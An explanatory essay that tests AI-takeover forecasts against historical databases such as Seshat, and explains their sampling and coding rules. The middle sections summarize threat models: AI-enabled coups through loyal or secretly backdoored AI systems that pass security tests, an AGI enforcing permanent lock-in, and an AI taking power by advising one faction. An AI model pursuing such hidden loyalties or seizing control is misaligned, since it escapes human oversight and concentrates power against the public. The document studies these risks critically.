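# Testing claims about capability jumps and power concentration against cross-cultural historical databases

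## The question and the historical databases

Cross-cultural historical databases record facts about many past societies in a common format so that researchers can compare the societies statistically. One of them, Seshat: Global History Databank, covers villages, chiefdoms, states and empires from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Its founders built it to test rival theories of why societies grow, organize and collapse.

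Such databases also bear on an assumption in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, which is that a sudden gain in military or informational capability would let a few people, or one AI system, take power and keep it. Some of these forecasts end in lock-in, an arrangement of power or values so stable that it lasts indefinitely. Past societies acquired bronze, cavalry, writing and gunpowder at very different dates, and coded records of what followed may show whether such gains usually led to lasting concentrations of power.

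Such a gain is a capability jump, meaning a large increase in what a group can do by force or with information, made quickly relative to its rivals. The assumption contains three claims, and historical data could contradict any of them.

- Dominance: a capability jump makes one polity dominate others. (A polity is any independent political unit, from a village to an empire.) It would count against this claim if early adopters of a weapon grew no faster than their neighbours, or if the neighbours copied it before anyone could exploit the lead.
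- Narrower rule: a capability jump lets fewer people rule within a polity. It would count against this claim if rule stayed as widely shared as before, or spread.
- Persistence: the result lasts. It would count against this claim if the enlarged states broke up, or the narrow ruling groups lost their hold, within a few generations.

Dominance involves concentration between polities, where the largest ones govern a growing share of the world's people or land. Narrower rule involves concentration within a polity, where fewer people make the decisions and face fewer checks. Hariri and Wingender draw the same distinction in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*, writing that arms affect the distribution of power domestically and internationally.

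Concentration of power between polities and concentration within them can change independently. In the nineteenth century the United States overran the Comanches, a mounted power that had controlled the southern Great Plains, along with other Native American polities of the region. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, call the result the most powerful modern "megaempire". Power became more concentrated between polities, but US citizens continued to elect a Congress and a president throughout. The encyclopedia entry *Hawaiian Kingdom* classes Hawaii's government as an absolute monarchy until 1840 and a constitutional one afterwards, so power within the kingdom became less concentrated while its territory stayed the same. A finding that cavalry produced larger empires would therefore not show how many people governed them.

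### How Seshat samples the past

Researchers founded Seshat in 2011, and the University of Oxford's Centre for the Study of Social Cohesion now hosts its website. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team chooses its societies. The team divided the world into ten regions and picked three "natural geographic areas" in each. These are fixed areas of roughly 100 by 100 km, bounded by natural features such as a river basin, a coastal plain or an island.

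Within each region the team wanted one area where centralized societies appeared early, one that ideally had none until after 1500 CE, and one in between. For Europe these are Latium (the area around Rome), Iceland and the Paris Basin, respectively. "Early" is relative to the region. Susiana, in Iran, and the Big Island of Hawai'i are both the early areas of their regions, but Susiana has a far longer history of large societies. Since 2017 the team has expanded the original 30 areas to 35.

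The spread lets researchers compare societies that had a capability with societies that lacked it. Turchin and colleagues noted in 2022 that a sample of Eurasian societies from the centuries after horse riding had reached all of them could not be used to measure the effects of cavalry, because every society in it would have cavalry. Societies in the Americas, where cavalry arrived very late, provide the comparison.

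The team uses each area only to choose which polities to study. It lists the polities that occupied the area at successive century marks (300 CE, 400 CE and so on), then collects data on each polity as a whole, however far it extended. For Upper Egypt, the list includes the New Kingdom of the pharaohs, the Kushite Empire, the Achaemenid Empire of Persia, the Ptolemies and Rome. A polity's own dates can differ from its dates in the area. The Achaemenid Empire, for example, began in 550 BCE but claimed Egypt only from 525. Where an area held too many small villages or chiefdoms to code each one, the team treats a culturally similar group of them as a "quasi-polity" and describes a typical member.

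The century marks are this design's most serious problem for the three claims, since a capability jump is by definition quick. When James Cook's expedition reached Hawaii in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. Western weapons followed, and the ruler of one chiefdom, Kamehameha I, used them to conquer most of the others. Archontology's *Hawaii* dates the unification of the whole archipelago to 1810. This is about as close to a capability jump as the pre-industrial record comes, and it took 32 years. A series with values only for 1700, 1800 and 1900 would show the islands before, during and after unification, but it could not distinguish a conquest within one generation from a slow merger. Seshat also omits any polity that rose and fell between two marks. Its coders enter dated changes within a polity's lifetime where the evidence permits, but the main statistical studies use 100-year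 steps. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, call that resolution "relatively coarse" and defend it as suitable for large-scale patterns.

Persistence is hard to measure for a different reason. As a rule of thumb, no single entry lasts more than three centuries, so the coders split long-lived states into phases, each with its own entry. A study of how long large states survived has to rejoin these phases first, because the length of an entry reflects the coding rule rather than how long the state lasted.

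### How history becomes a code

Seshat's specialists meet in a workshop and break a broad concept, such as social complexity, into quantities, such as population, or simple features that a society had or lacked, so nobody has to rate a society's complexity from 0 to 10. Research assistants try the scheme on a few test cases and revise it with the specialists. Then, supervised by more senior scholars, they search the literature on each polity and enter a code for each variable. They take ambiguous cases to experts on the society, and in a final round ask experts to check the decisions and fill gaps.

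A code can take more values than yes and no. Coders use "inferred present" when, for example, there is evidence of iron smelting from the periods before and after but none from the period itself. "Unknown" means that an expert has judged the matter unknown; a research assistant may enter only "suspected unknown". If smelting began at some point between 300 and 600 CE, the code for those centuries is "either absent or present", which, unlike "unknown", expresses uncertainty about timing. For uncertain numbers, the coder enters a range that should roughly match a 90 per cent confidence interval. When experts disagree, the coder enters every option as an alternative value. Each code comes with a paragraph of explanation and references.

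Seshat's *Egypt* entry for the Classic Old Kingdom, the pyramid-building state of about 2650 to 2350 BCE, is a good example. One of the coder's sources gives the capital, Memphis, a population of 30,000, and an estimate for the wider district, including migrants, ranges from 30,000 to 50,000. Seshat's *Population of the Largest Settlement* table therefore has two rows for this polity, 30,000 and 50,000. The coder's note also cites a third estimate of only 6,000 people, based on the site's 31 hectares and an assumed density of 193 people per hectare. The table has no row for that figure in the Old Kingdom, though 6,000 is the lower bound for the preceding period.

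Yes-or-no variables work the same way. Scholars disagree about whether the Old Kingdom had professional judges, so the coders entered both "present" and "absent". The Egyptologist Stephen Quirke holds that a title often translated as "judge" was a general word for an official, and Barry Kemp holds that judging belonged to men in authority generally and not to a specialist body. Hratch Papazian, however, describes a distinct layer of judicial administration that investigated discrepancies in the handling of grain.

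That variable is one of eleven in a summary score for the specialization of government. The table lists all eleven, with the evidence in Seshat.

| Component | Code | Evidence in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Professional officers | present | A state-run army, with titles such as "Overseer of the quiver" |
| Professional soldiers | unknown | The same evidence |
| Professional priests | absent | Priests worked in rotating shifts |
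| Full-time bureaucrats | present | Overseers of granaries and the treasury |
| Specialized government buildings | present | Provincial granaries with courts for measuring grain |
| Examination system | absent | No note |
| Promotion on merit | present | Later tomb biographies of officials |
| Formal legal code | absent | Property law and written deeds, but no full code |
| Professional judges | present and absent | Egyptologists disagree |
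| Professional lawyers | present | Permanent court officials, who may have been judges |
| Courts | present | Permanent court officials, with the vizier at their head |

To get the score, Turchin and colleagues add up the eleven codes and scale the sum from 0 to 1. For the Old Kingdom, six are present, three absent, one disputed and one unknown, so its score is between 6/11 (0.55) and 8/11 (0.73). They handle gaps and disputes in their predictor variables with multiple imputation, which fills each gap many times with plausible values and carries the resulting spread into the final estimate. Imputation cannot correct a questionable code of "present". For example, the merit code requires evidence of a formal, institutionalized system, but the coder noted that Egypt probably had no regular procedure of that kind.

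The score for government is one of three measures that make up "social complexity" in the 2022 study. The second, scale, combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. The Old Kingdom is coded as having 1 to 1.5 million people and 75,000 to 350,000 square kilometres. All three figures enter as base-10 logarithms, so one unit means a tenfold difference, and choosing 50,000 rather than 30,000 people for Memphis raises the settlement figure by only 0.22. The third measure, hierarchy, averages the number of levels in the settlement pattern (4 to 5 for the Old Kingdom), the administration (7) and the army (3 to 7), which gives between 4.7 and 6.3. The army's range is wide because Egypt had commanders but no professional military, and the coder took the upper figure from the administration.

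Military technology has its own summary score, MilTech. It combines 46 yes-or-no variables in six classes: metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. A weapon counts only if there is evidence that the society used it, not just that it knew about it. Old Kingdom soldiers had copper and bronze, bows, slings, spears, axes and cowhide shields, but no horses, iron weapons or metal armour.

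### What the codes leave out

Neither MilTech nor the three complexity measures count how many people made the decisions. This matters for the Old Kingdom, where the distribution of power changed. According to the narrative at the head of the entry, the king's relatives held most of the high offices in the Third Dynasty. Outsiders entered the administration in growing numbers under the Fourth, and by the Fifth the vizier, the chief official, had become powerful in his own right. Between the Fifth and Sixth Dynasties, provincial nobles gradually took control of the royal centres that governed estates and villages across the country. A historian would call that a loosening of royal power, but the score for government cannot reflect it, because a full-time bureaucrat adds the same point whether he answers to a king, a council or a local magnate.

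In *Variable Hierarchy*, part of Seshat's codebook, the levels of "degree of centralization", the variable with the most promising name, describe how firmly the centre controls the regions. "Nominal", for instance, applies where regional rulers keep their own taxes and armies and pay the overall ruler only formal allegiance, as in Japan during the Sengoku period. The variable does not distinguish rule by a dictator from rule by an elected assembly, since either can govern a tightly centralized state. In the coder's note, Egypt's Old Kingdom is a "unitary state" from 2650 to 2200 BCE, a period that includes much of the nobles' rise.

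Testing the claim about narrower rule therefore requires either data from elsewhere or a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for something that can't be observed directly. Seshat's newer material on "power transitions" lists successive rulers, usually with dates, and tags violent or irregular successions as, for example, a military revolt, an external invasion or the assassination of the predecessor. This is more useful for judging how securely rulers held power than how many others had a say during their rule.

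### Other databases

Older cross-cultural databases come from anthropology. George Murdock's Ethnographic Atlas, which he published as a book in 1967, now covers more than 1,200 societies, mostly as observers described them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Two years later, Murdock and Douglas White selected 186 well-described societies for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. They tied each society to a particular place and date, and spaced the societies out so that close neighbours with a shared history would not be counted as independent cases. Both collections describe kinship, economy and community life in detail, including in small societies that left no writing. For politics, they mainly record the number of levels of authority above the local community, with one for a simple chiefdom, two for a complex one, and three or more for a state.

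These databases normally record each society only once, which limits their use for studying what follows a capability jump. They can show that societies with horses also tend to have more levels of hierarchy, but not whether the horses came first, because they have no record of a society before and after it acquired them. Researchers have found partial solutions. One study of 93 Austronesian cultures used the family tree of their languages to infer the order in which human sacrifice and social classes appeared. That inference depends on the accuracy of the tree and of the model of change behind it. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine instead coded successive prehistoric cultures, which provides a real sequence in time, but in broad categories. His variable for social stratification has just three values (no classes, two classes, three or more).

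Samples in which specialists score the distribution of power itself come closest to measuring concentration within a polity. The autocracy index that Gary Feinman and colleagues published in 2026, for example, combines concentrated power with the exclusion of citizens from it. These samples contain fewer cases, and unless the specialists score the same society at several dates, they too can only be used to compare different places, not to follow one place through a change.

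Measuring concentration between polities requires another dataset. Seshat covers only the polities that held 35 particular places, so it can't be used to calculate the largest empire's share of the world's land. It also lacks borders (Culture Digital Skills, *Mapping Seshat data to historical polities with Cliopatria*). *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) supplies them for more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE. Its maps can show when land came under the control of fewer, larger states, but not who governed within them. Seshat's main sample stops at the industrial period, for which Hariri and Wingender's dataset tracks the adoption of arms technology from 1816 to 2023.

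### Seshat's size and current release

In May 2020 the Seshat databank held nearly 400,000 coded values for over 400 polities, but that year's release, Equinox2020, included only a carefully checked portion of 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables. The 2022 study of social complexity used 373 societies from that release. By December 2025 Seshat's public database had 26,068 records on social complexity for 619 polities, 17,536 on warfare for 376, and about 3,450 power transitions in 264. A study that relates weapons to the growth of states needs data on both warfare and social complexity, so it can use at most 376 of these polities.

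Equinox2020 has had two successors. François, Chalstrey and colleagues presented the first in *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, and Seshat's *Data* page lists Polaris-2026 as the current release. Equinox2020 remains available for repeating the published analyses.

Much of the quantitative work on long-run history relies on Seshat. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the mathematical modelling of history, and found that 29.9 per cent engage with Seshat. Several studies that reach the same conclusion may therefore share the same codes and the same mistakes.

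## The view that a capability lead lets a small group take power

Writers who forecast that AI will give a very small group power argue mainly from what future AI systems could do. They cite history either as a precedent for sudden conquest or as a record of the limits on rulers that AI would remove.

### A lead over the whole world

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strongest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the entire world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the size of the lead required depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy is not sufficient for domination, because the holder may also have to withstand every present and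 future attack.

The usual explanation of how anyone could get so far ahead is that progress might become extremely fast. If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Some forecasters expect this kind of acceleration, which they call an intelligence explosion, once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation would then build the next one sooner.

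In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the subject. The members discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One member replied that the team need only outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He expected that someone would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force before the firm could seize other people's. He agreed that a very fast change could still give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if what it owned suddenly became what mattered most. Without such a rapid change,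 he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The group also proposed the example of the United States in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few more cities might not have defeated it. Grace argued that the United States might have dominated the world this way, but that a small group inside it would have found that hard. The United States never tried to use its four-year monopoly for conquest, so a state can hold an enormous lead without using it to dominate others, though we can only guess whether the United States would have succeeded if it had tried.

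### Why rulers have needed other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group would need to take over only one state, rather than outmatch the whole world. If that state were far enough ahead in AI, its new rulers might go on to control the others.

Their argument starts from the premise that even dictators have so far depended on many people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and any of these people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. AI could end this dependence. If machines can fight, administer and produce, a ruler no longer has to win anyone over, and a general strike achieves nothing because the ruler can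 replace the strikers. The ruler could even discard the people who helped with the coup.

The argument depends on a very large number of AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Because the copies would never stop working, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. By comparison, about 20 million people worldwide now work full-time in research and development across all fields.

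Someone could turn this workforce against a state in several ways, most openly by making it loyal to a leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because heads of state already have legitimate authority over the armed forces, and it is hard to specify in advance what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree.

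Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might tell the company's AI researchers to build a secret loyalty to the executive into the next generation of systems, and those systems would then build it into their successors. Years later, the military might buy systems that had passed every security test but were still loyal to the executive. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become harder to detect, particularly if the developer has much better AI than its auditors.

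Finally, a few people could keep the best systems to themselves. A company that automates AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors, and its leaders or a government could then restrict access on grounds of security. With exclusive access, they could hack into an army's robots, or design and build weapons in secret without employing anyone who might report them. Building weapons in secret is the only one of the report's paths to a coup with military AI that could succeed if the state had never automated its own forces. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to insert, since no outsider would have systems good enough to find them.

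The historical evidence in the report concerns ordinary coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with tiny forces: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and 10 carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These cases show that plotters need few active helpers to take power if everyone else stands aside, but they show much less about keeping it. French troops restored M'Ba within days, while Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, governed until 2001. The report also acknowledges that coups have been rare in stable democracies, so its warning about those countries depends on AI removing the need for cooperation.

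Past rulers tried to obtain soldiers loyal only to them. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from distant lands and raised them as an elite cavalry, the mamluks, who had no local families or factions to serve. In 1250 the mamluks murdered the sultan and took the throne. The case supports the premise that armed supporters can always turn on a ruler. For the coup argument to hold, AI would have to be loyal in a way that no human army has been.

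### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. It adds two slower routes, one of which is economic. Automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and governments would lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who now produce the wealth and pay the taxes. A company or country that kept a monopoly on advanced AI for long enough might become richer than the rest of the world combined.

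Hadshar calls the other route epistemic interference, in which most people can no longer understand what is happening and organize against it. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Companies might hide what their systems can do, and the AI advisers that people rely on might favor the firms that built them. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the routes, and expects it to contribute to concentration rather than cause it alone. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argued that these gradual changes could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. The interview describes a United States in which people still vote for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes.

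That scenario would be hard to detect in a historical database. A coder who looked for elections and an assembly would find both before and after the change, and so would enter the same codes. Detecting the change would require a variable for who actually made the decisions.

Hadshar's historical examples only partly support this view. The printing press helped move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists, but neither left a handful of people in charge. Hadshar replies that earlier machines each replaced one kind of labour, while AI could replace many kinds at once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a future project of that size might need almost none. The profile also lists reasons why power might stay distributed: AI might improve less than forecasters expect, competitors might catch up, voters and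 regulators might react in time, and people trying to seize power might not trust their own AI systems.

### Why AI might make power permanent

Power gained through a coup or a monopoly could still end when the leader dies. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove this limit too. Suppose one country or alliance already dominates the world and wants a constitution of its choosing to last forever. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, that country or alliance could proceed as follows.

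- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
- It puts that AGI in a position to succeed, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
- It stores copies in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy the enforcer.
- It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have kept their goals while learning new things.

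MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant. The meaning of a constitution normally drifts because each generation reinterprets it, but an exact copy of the original interpreter would keep interpreting it the same way.

MacAskill accepts that civilization has been in constant flux, which is the obvious objection to this view, but he argues that technology could remove the causes. Rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes after their deaths. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals upset whatever they left behind. Digital minds need not age, a ruler could design the values of new ones, and a civilization that had already discovered almost everything would face few surprises. MacAskill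 compares this process to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. The argument could hold without a single world power, because several states could each keep what they had if defence became permanently easier than attack.

The rulers would not need all these tools on the first day. They could entrench themselves for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the rulers have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps, which together last more than 10,000 years. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The argument therefore works only if the yearly risk of losing power falls as a regime gets older. Even then, the chance of survival shrinks towards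 zero over enough steps unless later steps are safer than earlier ones.

MacAskill's historical examples mainly show that people in power want to stay there and to suppress rival beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and eliminated Catharism for good. It had vanished from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants out of the same motive, but she failed to suppress their beliefs because her successor, Elizabeth I, reversed her policy and executed Catholics a few years later. MacAskill's most favourable case is the US Constitution, which has kept some of its founders' values in recognizable form for more than two centuries, though partly by dividing power.

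The coup report and MacAskill's essay come from the research organization Forethought, where Hadshar also works. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

### The conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the fullest historical case that a small group can conquer suddenly. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, compares three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century. The table gives his figures and dates.

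| Commander | Force | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons in 1519 | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Captured the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control complete in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men, from 1506 | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Took strategic ports by 1513 |

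Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. At Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people, he took the emperor hostage and governed through him. A second Spanish force, twice the size of his own, then landed to arrest him. He defeated it and added its survivors to his army. When the city rose against the Spaniards in 1520, they fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

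Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, has technology and cunning that are better but not vastly better, knows little about the place at the start, and quarrels internally. Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the difference was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. On this view, an AI system would not need godlike technology to take power. It could advise one human faction against the others and end up in charge after that faction won.

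Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox swept through Mexico between the Spanish retreat and the final siege, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lessons might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long histories. The order of events in Mexico supports him, since Cortés controlled the emperor before smallpox came, and the disease also killed many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo later put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at above 10 per cent, and possibly above 50. He also points out that no plague helped Afonso, but Afonso took ports and never tried to conquer a whole empire. Both empires that fell had epidemics, so the three cases cannot show how often a small force would conquer an empire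 without one.

Local allies are another problem for this view. At the final siege, Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of Cortés's army. Members of Grace's reading group argued about this in 2014, and Kokotajlo replied in the thread years later that an AI system would have human allies too. That is a fair defence of his own claim, which is about who ends up in charge, but it does not support the claim that a small group could do without supporters. Cortés needed a great many, and he got them because the Aztecs had made enemies.

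The most damaging objection is that Kokotajlo chose successful cases. He answers that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. He had not heard of Afonso until he guessed that a third case must exist and looked for one. But looking for another success does not reveal the failures, and there were some. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, took about 600 men into the same region in 1539 and died there. The survivors left in 1543 without holding any territory. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

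The explanation from experience has particular trouble accounting for de Soto's failure, since he had seen Pizarro's methods at first hand. Kokotajlo responds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. That is true, but it suggests a narrower lesson, that a small force may have had its best chance against a large, centralized state with discontented subjects. An invader who captured an emperor could give orders through officials who already obeyed the emperor. The peoples de Soto met had chiefs, but no single ruler whose capture would give him control of the whole region.

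None of the three commanders kept supreme power. The Spanish Crown suspended Cortés as governor within a few years, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and opponents at home had Afonso demoted. The conquests concentrated power in Spain and Portugal at the expense of other polities, but the small groups that carried them out soon lost control to these larger states.

### What the arguments predict about the past

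Each argument implies a pattern that researchers could look for in historical data. Most also contain a premise about AI that no past society satisfied, so the data can test only the part of those arguments that applies to people.

| Argument | Pattern to expect in past societies | Premise with no past instance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Polities with a sudden military lead absorb their rivals before the rivals copy it | A technology that speeds up its own improvement, and a lead over the entire world |
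| Loyal AI workforces | Fewer people share in decisions where rulers need fewer people to fight, administer and produce | Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse |
| Secret loyalties | Rulers who depend on one guard or one supplier of force lose power to it more often | Agents that build their hidden loyalty into their successors |
| Exclusive access | Power narrows more when a few people control a new capability than when it spreads | A few people who can use a capability on a vast scale without human helpers |
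| Gradual concentration | Power narrows without a coup when rulers stop depending on most people's work or taxes | An economy that needs almost no human labour |
| Lock-in | A regime's yearly risk of falling declines with age, and better tools of control lengthen its life | Rulers who do not die, and enforcers whose goals never change |
| Conquistador precedent | Small forces with a modest lead often defeat much larger polities, even when failures are counted | None for the human cases; an AI system as the conqueror |

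The premise that rulers need supporters is the easiest to misread. A study might find that rulers shared power with fewer people whenever new weapons let fewer people do the fighting. That would support the link between needing people and sharing power with them, but it would not show what happens when rulers need no supporters at all, because that has never happened.

Testing the conquistador precedent would require a list of expeditions, including those that failed. Seshat cannot provide one because it records polities. It can include New Spain as a successor to the Aztec Empire, but not de Soto's expedition, which founded no polity.

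## The view that military revolutions build larger states

Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history and helped found Seshat, argues that war between polities did more than anything else to turn villages into states and states into empires. In his view, the largest steps followed military revolutions, in which a new weapon or way of fighting spread across whole regions. In 2021 and 2022, he and his colleagues supported this with two statistical studies of Seshat's data, and he restated the case in a 2025 book. The studies come closer than most work that uses coded historical data to testing the dominance claim, but Turchin explains the growth of states differently from forecasters of AI takeover.

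### From deadlier weapons to larger states

Turchin's theory, cultural multilevel selection, starts from two opposing pressures. *Multilevel Selection II* gives the example of a duke who governs a province for a king. The duke would rather keep the province's taxes than pass them on, and when most dukes keep theirs, the kingdom falls apart. But large polities usually defeat small ones, so a duchy that breaks away may soon lose its independence to a neighbour. States grow when the danger from outside outweighs the attractions of independence.

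Turchin and colleagues (2022) argue that better weapons make war deadlier, so a defeat is more likely to end a polity's existence. Small, divided or badly organized polities then disappear faster, and the survivors tend to have large populations, effective central control and specialized officials. This is roughly natural selection among whole societies, except that a society can also save itself by copying a stronger rival. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets 2021) includes such selective imitation in the mechanism, alongside competition and war.

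Large states usually formed by combining smaller units, and the units often outlived the state. After Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, the Romans turned the tribes' lands into about 300 districts and grouped them into about 60 larger ones that matched the old tribal confederations. The Carolingian empire, which later ruled the same land, broke up along similar lines in the ninth century, first into kingdoms, then duchies, then counties, and in some places into the lands around single castles. The Capetian kings had to rebuild France from the bottom, taking the castles around Paris one by one. Just before the French Revolution, several of France's 40 provinces were still named after Gallic confederations, such as Auvergne, after the Arverni.

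Turchin's main example of a military revolution is cavalry, which nomads of the Eurasian steppe developed around 1000 BCE. In *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin (2009) counted more than sixty "mega-empires" (states that controlled at least a million square kilometres at their peak) between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE. Eastern Asia had the highest concentration of them. He proposed that nomad raids there pushed farming states to combine for defence, and that these larger states in turn pushed the nomads into larger confederations.

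Turchin's *The Pivot of History* describes two ways that farming states responded to mounted enemies. Iran and Mesopotamia adopted cavalry fairly quickly, and it became the main striking force of a series of empires from Assyria to Parthia. China and Rome struggled to get enough horses, so they fought with infantry. They made up for its slowness by recruiting huge numbers of soldiers, which required a large state.

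China and Rome fit the dominance claim poorly, because they grew very large while they had little of the new capability. The claim predicts that whoever holds a lead will absorb the others, whereas Turchin's theory predicts larger polities wherever a weapon raises the stakes of war, no matter who had it first. Evidence that states in a region grew after cavalry arrived would support his theory, but would not show that early adopters had beaten late ones.

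### Why weapons spread to rivals

In the 2021 study, Turchin and colleagues asked what makes military technology advance. They measured that technology with MilTech, the summary score for 46 military technologies. They used a statistical model called dynamic regression to predict each area's MilTech from its MilTech and other conditions one century earlier. The data covered 373 polities in 35 areas.

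They tested a theory from Rein Taagepera and Michael Kremer that more people means more inventors and that existing inventions make new ones easier. The equation is dT/dt = kNT, where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant, so doubling either N or T doubles the growth rate of technology. This treats the whole world as one pool of inventors, which was not true for most of history. The team therefore added measures of contact, such as an area's distance from the Silk Routes across Eurasia and how closely its language was related to those of other areas. They also added IronCav, which scores the arrival of iron metallurgy and cavalry in a region from 0 (neither) to 2 (both).

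All of these predicted higher MilTech a century later. The team standardised the variables, so each coefficient gives the change in MilTech, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. The coefficients were 0.047 for IronCav, 0.039 for world population, 0.037 for related languages, 0.027 for closeness to the Silk Routes and 0.020 for farm yields, though the effect of yields disappeared in some checks. An area's own earlier MilTech had a far larger coefficient, 1.04, since societies seldom forget how to make weapons. The full model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in MilTech. Without the terms for past values, it accounts for 72 per cent.

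Iron and horses also count towards MilTech, so IronCav might have predicted MilTech partly because the two measures overlap. The team repeated the analysis with only projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour and fortifications, and got essentially the same result.

Neither a polity's scale nor the sophistication of its government, infrastructure, money and records had any detectable effect on its later MilTech. Its place in the network of trade and war was a much better predictor. This surprised the team, which had expected large states to have better weapons because they could afford siege engines and had the officials to organize an army. If a large state could develop weapons from its own resources and keep them from its rivals, its size should have predicted a lead a century later.

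Arabia is a good example. It had only small-scale polities in the early first millennium CE, but around 300 CE, as it became involved in Roman and Persian trade, it acquired much of the military equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia. A few centuries later it became the centre of an empire. The team also counted how many specific weapons and defences each area shared with others. Areas first had ten or more in common with another area between 3000 and 2500 BCE. More areas reached that number over time, until regions around the world had similar sets.

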